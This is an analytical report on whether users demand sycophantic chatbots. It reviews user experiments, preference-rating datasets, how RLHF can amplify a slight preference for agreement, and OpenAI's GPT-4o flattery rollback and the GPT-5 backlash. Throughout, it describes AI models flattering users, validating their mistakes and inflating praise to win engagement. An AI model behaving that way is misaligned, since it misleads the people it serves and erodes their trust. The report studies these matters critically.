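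People found the moderately warm versions the most likeable and engaging, and liked the warmest less. The median model released in 2025 would have scored 0.28 on the same warmth scale, so ordinary chatbots were already mildly warm. Naveed and Fain's hard-sycophantic version was fairly extreme and did not put people off, but a sufficiently extreme flatterer would if people respond to agreement as they do to warmth.

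The data do not show that companies have set their chatbots exactly at the satiation point, where the curve levels off, though Conlon and Schwardmann consider this possible. The default could also be anywhere on the plateau beyond that point. None of the four studies tested a chatbot slightly less sycophantic than the default, such as one that accepted the user's framing 35% of the time instead of 50%. If users liked such a chatbot just as much, a firm could reduce sycophancy without making them less happy.

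The curve also shows an average, so a flat curve could mean that nobody cares about extra sycophancy, or that a fifth of users love it and another fifth can't stand it. The difference matters to anyone thinking of selling a flattering chatbot, because they need only the users who love it. Cheng and colleagues tested whether traits such as personality and attitudes to AI made people especially fond of the sycophantic version, and found none that clearly did. But they compared it with a disapproving chatbot, which hardly anyone would enjoy, so this was a poor way to find people who want more sycophancy than the default.

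### Are personal problems different?

The studies also covered different topics, which might explain the results without any satiation point. Perhaps people want unlimited validation about personal matters but none about subjects like money or politics. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. asked about personal matters and found that people preferred sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann used decisions about money, games and forecasts, Naveed and Fain used politics, and neither pair found any benefit from extra sycophancy.

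Naveed and Fain's results are the best evidence that topic alone does not explain the pattern. People discussing the same three policies preferred the default chatbot to the objective version, but did not prefer the sycophantic versions to the default. Topic might still affect the point at which more flattery stops making a chatbot more appealing. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, many of the decisions came with a bonus for a good answer, which gave people a reason to want information. Participants also seem to have wanted help rather than comfort, since they were keener to consult a chatbot when a question had a correct answer than when it was a moral one.

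Some of the thirty decisions were matters of personal judgment, like how much to give the stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann report only the average across all the tasks, so we can't tell whether people enjoyed extra sycophancy more in those decisions. Kirk and colleagues varied the topic at random, with some people discussing emotional and personal matters and others British policy debates. Emotional conversations made the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable on a 100-point scale in the first session, an advantage that shrank over the month. This shows that the topic affects how much people like a chatbot overall, but not whether people with personal problems want a more agreeable one.

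None of the four teams ran the direct test, which would give people discussing their own conflicts a blind choice between an ordinary chatbot and one made more sycophantic. The satiation account therefore has good support for practical decisions and some support for political discussions, but for quarrels and romantic relationships it rests only on analogy. This gap is serious because users are most likely to want validation when they seek personal advice.

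### Agreement or tone?

People who turned against Naveed and Fain's objective version may have disliked how it spoke to them. Its instructions were to skip unnecessary praise, be brief, and point out flaws in the user's reasoning "even when not asked", while the sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the chatbot expressed it.

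In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of tone from the effect of taking the reader's side by writing every reply in both a warm, informal tone and a neutral, machine-like one. Readers still gave higher ratings for quality and for their likelihood of returning when replies took their side, and tone had no clear effect on either rating. Tone did affect trust in the chatbot's integrity. Taking the reader's side increased that trust by 0.57 points less when the tone was warm. A chatbot that criticizes its users may therefore be able to regain some of the trust it loses by being friendly.

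A warmer tone also makes chatbots more appealing by itself. Averaged over the month, people in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated the warmer versions 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone, but removing every affirming phrase from the neutral chatbot probably also made it sound colder.

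So people seem to like both agreement and warmth. They prefer agreement to being told that they behaved badly, whatever the tone. The difference between an objective chatbot and an ordinary one is smaller, and tone could explain some or even all of the preference for the ordinary one. If it explains all of it, a chatbot that disagreed as often as the objective one, but kindly, would be as popular as the ordinary one. People would then be getting sycophancy from ordinary chatbots only because it comes with a warmer tone.

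### Does the appeal last?

Most of these conversations were very short. Participants had three exchanges with each chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, and an average of about 3.4 per topic in Naveed and Fain's. People who like compliments at first may find them irritating after many more exchanges, which conversations this short would not show.

Ibrahim and colleagues examined this in their fourth study, which lasted three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans at random to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about topics such as relationships and everyday habits. The researchers asked about unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that validation could do harm.

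Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful, and felt better understood than people with either of the other two chatbots. Their sense of being understood grew slightly, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the chatbot and friends and family was 0.37 points smaller for them than for people with the neutral chatbot.

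People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot set a standard that friends had trouble meeting, since satisfaction was lower mainly among those who felt the chatbot came close to understanding them as well as people did. The effect is small (*d* = 0.20), and it isn't evidence against demand, since people often want things that leave them a little worse off. But people who rated a chatbot after three exchanges could not have taken this effect into account.

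In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. People gradually tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones at about the same rate. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run.

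Participants' sense of being understood rose over the weeks in the trial where chatbots affirmed their views and fell in the trial where chatbots acted like companions. The difference in chatbot behavior might explain this, or the difference in topic, since many of Kirk and colleagues' participants were discussing policy. People may find it easier to keep enjoying agreement, which responds to whatever they have just said, than a personality that is the same every day.

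As people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to enjoy the warm versions less, they also became more attached to them. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month for everyone, and faster for those with warmer versions. So people may keep using a chatbot, and miss it when it goes, even as they like it less. Demand inferred from continued use may therefore reflect attachment more than pleasure.

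Neither trial shows how long people would tolerate a chatbot that agrees with them more than the default does. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their sycophantic chatbot with neutral and challenging ones, and Kirk and colleagues varied warmth. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only six or seven conversations in about an hour, divided between two versions. Demand that levelled off in that hour could decline after a month of constant flattery.

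### Would unpaid users choose the same way?

All four teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Payment cannot easily explain why people preferred one chatbot to another, since the researchers paid everyone regardless of which one they got. But it could have made the preference stronger or weaker.

Conlon and Schwardmann paid extra for good answers in many of the tasks and for conversations that were "engaged and on-topic", which gave people a reason to prefer a useful chatbot to a soothing one. Participants in the personal studies described problems because a researcher had asked them to. Someone who opens a chatbot right after a row with her sister may want approval far more than someone recalling an old disagreement for $4. Cheng and colleagues also kept the stakes fairly low in their live chat to avoid distressing people.

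Payment is a bigger problem for measuring continued use. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study got a $10 bonus for finishing. Of those with a chatbot, 84% completed all twelve conversations, and people with the challenging one were not noticeably more likely to drop out. Many people will put up with an argumentative chatbot for $10, so this result doesn't show that they would stay with one as readily as with an agreeable one without the bonus.

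Paid participants also could not leave for a competitor, as dissatisfied customers can. At most, they could say which chatbot they wanted next. Even in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where that answer could have real consequences, it affected only one more conversation of a few minutes. Ordinary users choose a chatbot for months, and they also consider its price, its abilities and the information it already has about them. Those considerations could easily outweigh a preference that 54.6% of people express when everything else is equal, or the preference could determine which of two otherwise similar products people choose.

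## Do the ratings used to train chatbots reward flattery?

People who rate replies for AI developers make much the same blind choice as the participants in those experiments, but their choices also help to train the next chatbot. If raters favour flattery, chatbots' default agreeableness could reflect what people enjoy. Most of the researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed believe something like this, but the newer evidence supports only part of it. Raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, often when the user is right, and chatbots also become sycophantic for reasons that have little to do with what people like.

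### The original case

The common explanation draws heavily on a study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being picked when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be picked.

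In a second test, crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed. Sharma and colleagues made each agreeing reply as convincing as they could by picking the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

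These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and they could not look anything up. If they picked the wrong reply, they probably found its argument convincing. So ratings can reward sycophancy even when raters don't want it.

### A small lean towards agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked the explanation against three preference datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two replies, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, paid annotators in five countries chose among four replies. The team kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim, and an AI grader placed each reply on the seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

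They then counted how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of pairs, equally agreeable in 51.8% and less agreeable in 19.8%. The net margin is the first figure minus the last, or 8.6 percentage points. The last column below leaves out the ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Net margin | More agreeable reply won, ties excluded |
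|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable, so raters usually had to choose on other grounds. When the replies did differ in agreeableness, raters still chose the less agreeable one at least 41% of the time. Some of the remaining preference for agreeable replies may have other causes. For example, a visitor to Chatbot Arena might pick the more agreeable reply because it came from the better model.

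The grading is also rough. When the team repeated it with two other AI graders, any two graders' verdicts on which reply was more agreeable, including ties, matched in only 54% to 61% of pairs. But the margin was positive in every dataset with all three graders.

### When the user is right, and when the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also split the margins by the kind of claim, because a positive margin does not show that raters like sycophancy. Agreeing with a valid claim is not sycophantic, and a dataset full of valid claims would produce a positive margin even if no rater cared about being agreed with.

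| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the lean was much smaller or reversed when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. In Chatbot Arena, it was strongest in these cases. The Chatbot Arena result is the best sign in any of the datasets that people want to hear they are right when they are not. Cheng and colleagues found that people favoured a chatbot that took their side on the same kind of question.

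Still, the 23.4 points may partly reflect a preference for gentler criticism, because a soft challenge counts as more agreeable than a strong one even though both tell the user that the claim is wrong. A stricter measure counts only replies that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Across all the Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred reply failed to do so in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected reply in 8.8%. The difference was about 2 points there and in HH-RLHF, and almost zero in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report this difference separately for invalid moral claims.

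They also counted the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected reply made this mistake in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred reply did in 2.2%. Voters' preference against unwarranted criticism was therefore about twice as strong as their preference for unwarranted agreement. An agreeable chatbot could win votes mainly because it rarely challenges users who are right.

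The instructions to raters might explain why the datasets differ. Chatbot Arena's visitors voted as they pleased, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators talked to the model about their values, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset. Their instructions included "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value". People who have just been thinking about their values may judge a flattering reply more harshly. Some of the Meta researchers also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best, so a replication by another team would be useful.

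*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena votes, unlike those in two other datasets, showed no preference for politer models. If courtesy in general does not appeal to these voters, they are probably drawn to what a reply says about them and their claims.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they accepted the user's framing no more often. Yet accepting the user's framing is one of the most common forms of sycophancy in chatbots, so something other than raters' choices must account for much of it.

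None of these comparisons isolates praise. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer by rewriting replies to 100 opinionated questions to agree more with the user and praise them. One rewritten reply, about exercise, complimented the user on an "insightful question". Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority preferred the flattering version only about half the time. But the raters had not asked the questions, so they could easily resist praise meant for someone else.

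### How training can enlarge a weak preference

A weak preference among raters can still produce a very sycophantic chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. The larger the majority of raters who prefer one reply to another, the further apart the developer's scoring system places the two. In an idealized version of training on those scores, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

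old probability × e^(β × score),

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose that before training, a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons. The most common scoring method then scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. After training, the odds of agreement are 55/45 raised to the power β, where a higher β means that training favors high-scoring replies more strongly.

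| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

With strong training, the chatbot agrees with almost every mistake users make, even though raters voted against agreeing 45% of the time. So a very sycophantic chatbot is not evidence that people strongly prefer sycophancy.

Real replies also differ in qualities such as accuracy and clarity, which can outweigh a small bonus for agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that training increases sycophancy only if agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. They tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available scoring systems. Agreeing replies scored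 higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

The same ratings can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results when they optimized replies with the scoring system used to train Claude 2. The model became more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes during training, but when the researchers instead picked the top-scoring reply from a batch, the replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

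Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they will mistake agreement with their misconceptions for accuracy. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but Community Alignment fits it less well, since its annotators also rated replies in their own conversations and hardly favoured agreement.

### Sycophancy before anyone rates a reply

If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear mostly when developers train on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model agreed with the user's stated opinion, where 50% was neutral.

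| Model | After learning to continue text | After training on example replies | After training on preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models sided with users well over half the time before they were trained as chatbots. Training on preferences made a clear difference only to Tülu 3. The largest increase late in training, in OLMo 3, came from a stage that used no human ratings and rewarded answers a computer could check, such as solutions to math problems.

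Yang and colleagues also tested models for giving way on facts and for social sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. They conclude that developers' choices of training text and example replies matter more than users' preferences.

That conclusion may go too far. Larger chatbots, which had undergone preference training, wrote many of the example replies, so the three models could have picked up raters' tastes indirectly. The three are also far smaller than leading commercial models, and their developers may have trained on preferences less intensively. But the results show that a model can become thoroughly sycophantic even when ratings contribute little directly.

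### Automated judges and user profiles

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and these AI judges can favor flattery more often than people do. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges favored the flattering version of the rewritten replies about 75% to 85% of the time, while people favored it about half the time. Scoring systems trained on human ratings favored it at close to the human rate.

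Developers also have to give such judges grading rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small model under judges that favoured either one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests and the others in 36.93%. The gap had grown from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points.

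The team had chosen those 20 values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, whereas 20 values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows how a developer could add sycophancy by accident, but not how often this happens.

A chatbot can also become more agreeable after training, when it is given information about its user. Many chatbots now store notes about each user and insert them into later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which invented users pressed doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone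 did not cause the increase.

Chatbots can also become more agreeable when given a real user's history. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how five models responded to personal dilemmas with and without each student's history. Memory profiles of the students raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

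Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of stored memories and questions that made models fail. In their benchmark, *PersistBench*, the memories led to sycophantic replies in a median of 97% of test cases across 18 models. Because the cases were selected this way, we can infer little from the figure about ordinary use.

Personalization can make a chatbot more or less independent of its user's views, depending on the chatbot's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models random descriptions of users. The models generally offered more emotional validation. They also became more willing to question how users saw their problems when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates.

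Someone who lets a chatbot remember that she is vegetarian presumably wants suitable recipes. If the chatbot also starts agreeing with her more about her quarrels, she didn't ask for that, and it could happen even if no rater preferred it.

### How far does default agreeableness reflect demand?

Some of the ratings used to train chatbots do reward flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured more agreeable replies to users who were wrong about moral matters, and voters in general seem to dislike being corrected without cause. Chatbots also respond to signs that a user wants agreement, whether or not the user would say so in a survey. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who sounded closed to criticism, compared with 14.0% from users who invited it.

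But the level of default agreeableness is a poor measure of how much agreement people want, because it also depends on example replies, automated judges, stored profiles and how hard the developer trains the model. Nobody has worked out how much each contributes to a commercial chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human ratings they examined, so they cannot say how much sycophancy those ratings would produce. Raters are also an imperfect substitute for users, because they judge a reply before anyone knows whether its advice was good.

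Demand may better explain why chatbots stay agreeable by default than how they became so. A firm can make a chatbot agreeable by accident and keep it that way because customers are content. Naveed and Fain's participants liked the default version more than the objective one, and firms such as OpenAI also watch users' thumbs-up ratings, so a developer that removed too much agreeableness would probably find out. To learn how much is too much, a firm has to change the chatbot people already use and see how they react, because ratings of single replies cannot show this.

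## What happened when ChatGPT became more flattering, and when users lost that model?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users more than before, and withdrew it within days because of complaints. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less, and thousands of people protested. These changes were not clean experiments, because OpenAI was not testing flattery and the versions differed in other ways too. But people were using ChatGPT for their own purposes and could leave when they liked, unlike the paid participants in most of the studies.

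### An update that did well in tests

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an extra training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that describes the testing in more detail. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, which OpenAI then A/B tested on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

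The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone liked HH less, finding it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results from users, and it chose to rely on the user results.

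OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. People complained right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI gave the model new instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The rollback took about a day. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

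### What the A/B test could and could not detect

In the A/B test, people came back more often to the more flattering chatbot, even though nobody had told them it was more flattering. This is important evidence of demand, and a better measure of it than ratings from people who don't plan to use the chatbot again.

But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more often users given HH came back. OpenAI has enough users to detect very small differences. If it gave each version to 500,000 people, a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, and about half of them returned on a given day, it could reliably detect a change of 0.3 percentage points. HH could therefore have clearly won the test and still made very little difference to most people.

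The test also can't show that people came back for the flattery, because it measured the combined effect of all HH's changes. HH's tendency to prolong conversations, for example, could have brought people back even without compliments. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams later traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, and they conclude, "Clearly, users liked flattery too much." But Shapira and colleagues showed that strong training can greatly enlarge a slight preference, so users may have liked flattery only a little.

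The version that users liked in the test may have caused such an outcry because the average concealed a minority who disliked it. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 users return each day to the old version. With the new version, 50 people who used to stay away start returning, while 30 who used to return are annoyed enough to stop. The firm counts 620 returning users instead of 600, so the new version wins. These numbers are invented, but 30 in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be 15 million people, more than enough to fill social media with complaints.

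Another possibility is that people minded the flattery only once they recognized it. Someone in an A/B test sees only her own conversations. If she asks about her plan for a bakery and hears that it has potential, she has no reason to think the chatbot would say the same about an obviously bad plan. After the release, users could compare screenshots, test the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas and find out that it praised those too. Within days, a compliment that had pleased someone could seem worthless.

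OpenAI's explanation was that it had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. But complaints began on the first day, too early for people to have tired of the flattery, as they may well do after a few weeks. The timing fits better if the complaints came from a vocal minority, or if users suddenly recognized the flattery. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI has not said whether usage fell that weekend. If it did not, most people probably either enjoyed the flattery or hardly noticed it.

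In an August 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT's flattery had been "just annoying" for most users and had encouraged delusions in some who were mentally fragile (transcribed in Singju Post, 2025). He did not say how he knew what most users felt, and the A/B test is evidence against his claim about them.

### The flattering version that stayed

The version OpenAI went back to, which dated from late March and which employees called GG, was itself fairly sycophantic. In a post quoted by Fortune, Altman said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of its new personality were very good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

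GG may be better evidence of demand than HH, because HH was an extreme version that lasted a long weekend and GG was the ordinary product that people kept using into the summer. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April to 700 million in August, so its flattery did not drive people away in large numbers. It is harder to tell whether the flattery attracted anyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the updates of early 2025 increased usage, but those updates also made ChatGPT more capable, and millions of people were trying chatbots for the first time.

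This fits the idea of a plateau beyond the satiation point. People used a somewhat sycophantic chatbot without much protest, but protested when the flattery became heavy enough to mock.

### Users who asked for the "yes man" back

Some people missed the flattery when OpenAI reduced it. In the same interview, the host, Cleo Abram, said she had heard that GPT-5 was less of a "yes man". Altman thought this was an improvement, but said it was sad to hear users ask for the old behaviour back. He recalled them saying, "I've never had anyone in my life be supportive of me." They told him they could see why it had been bad for other people's mental health, but that it had been great for theirs and had encouraged them to make changes in their lives.

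Altman's remark must have been about reactions to earlier changes, probably the ones OpenAI made after April. The interview appeared on 8 August, a day after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and Abram had been using the new model for only a couple of hours. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users' attachment* presents the remark as an explanation of the protest over GPT-5, which doesn't fit these dates.

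If Altman's account is accurate, these users are unusual, because they seem to have known the case against a flattering chatbot and wanted it anyway. That is closer to demand for open flattery than anything in the blind choices, where people often thought the chatbot was being objective. But this is a chief executive's recollection of several conversations, and he doesn't say how many people felt this way. It is also unclear how much of what they missed was flattery. Someone whose parents never told her she was doing a good job may have deserved the chatbot's praise.

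### The protest over GPT-5

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and most users immediately lost access to GPT-4o. The new model was less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) describes complaints that it was cold and sounded like an "overworked secretary". One Reddit user wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the protest the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying users, who needed the $20-a-month Plus subscription, according to Windows Central.

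The protest did not show in ChatGPT's overall usage. Four days after the launch, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that usage and growth looked great, though he was reluctant to draw firm conclusions so soon. Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model if the numbers were fine. Turley replied that the company wanted to build for its most committed users as well as its average ones, and that the data might not reflect how the committed users felt.

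Both answers are plausible, but four days was not long enough for many people to cancel a monthly subscription and get used to another chatbot. By October Turley sounded more worried. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever before and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

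This is the best sign that making ChatGPT less agreeable hurt OpenAI, but it is indirect. GPT-5 was colder as well as less agreeable, and people may have disliked only the coldness. A firm that is losing to a rival may also blame its chatbot's manner when the real cause is the rival's better product.

OpenAI responded by making its models warmer. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with "improvements to personality" and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company had withdrawn HH because it flattered people too much, but it spent the following winter trying to win back people who found its successor unfriendly. Turley told Heath that users were polarized between those who loved GPT-4o and those who felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better. If so, any setting will annoy someone, and the group that has just lost out will complain the loudest.

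### What did the protesters miss?

People can protest the loss of a flattering model without caring about flattery. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users whose workflows broke from users who felt the loss personally. Two studies of #keep4o posts on X give some idea of how common each complaint was.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. About 6% expressed both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories. One person described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

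Many users were angry about how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one person wrote. Lai found that 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the other posts, while talk of grief and friendship was not clearly more common in either group. Some of the protest might therefore have happened whatever OpenAI had removed. People often value something more when they are losing it than when they are deciding whether to get it, so the strength of the reaction is a poor guide to how many people would have sought out GPT-4o if they had never had it.

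*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts in 38 languages over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the posts, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Each of these could count towards up to two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

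| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies, such as naturalness or empathy | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25% |
| Help with particular tasks, and a shared history | 11% |

Praise and agreement are not on this list, but they may still have mattered. Wu had no category for them, and someone who enjoyed constant validation would probably describe it as empathy, trust or emotional support. Only the first two reasons are likely to include much validation, and they also include plenty of other things.

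The posts also come from few people. Lai's sample contains 381 accounts and Wu's contains 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. The posts show why committed users wanted GPT-4o, but not how many such users there were.

### How many people kept choosing GPT-4o?

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, partly because "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing the model each day. But most users could not have chosen it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the company had brought the model back only for paying subscribers.

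The relevant share is therefore the number of people who chose GPT-4o divided by the number who could have:

share of those able to choose = share of all users ÷ share of users who pay

According to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), about 35 million people, roughly 5% of weekly users, paid for the Plus or Pro plan in July 2025. If 5% could choose GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those able to choose. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published two weeks after the retirement, reports more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users. With that paying share, about 5.6%, 0.1% of all users is 1.8% of those able to choose.

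The calculation assumes that "0.1% of users" means 0.1% of weekly users, which OpenAI did not specify. It could also mean 0.1% of daily users. Fortune (2026) reads it that way and arrives at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. That estimate of daily users looks too low. If 900 million people use ChatGPT at least once a week, it must average at least 900 ÷ 7, or about 129 million, users a day, and probably far more, since many people use it more than once a week.

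The table shows how far the result depends on these assumptions.

| Meaning of "0.1% of users" | People choosing GPT-4o each day | People who could choose it | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 50 million consumer subscribers | 1.8% |
| 0.1% of 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 59 million, including paying business users | 1.5% |
| 0.1% of 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 35 million on Plus or Pro, as in July 2025 | 2.6% |
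| 0.1% of 129 million daily users, the lowest possible number | 129,000 | 50 million consumer subscribers | 0.3% |

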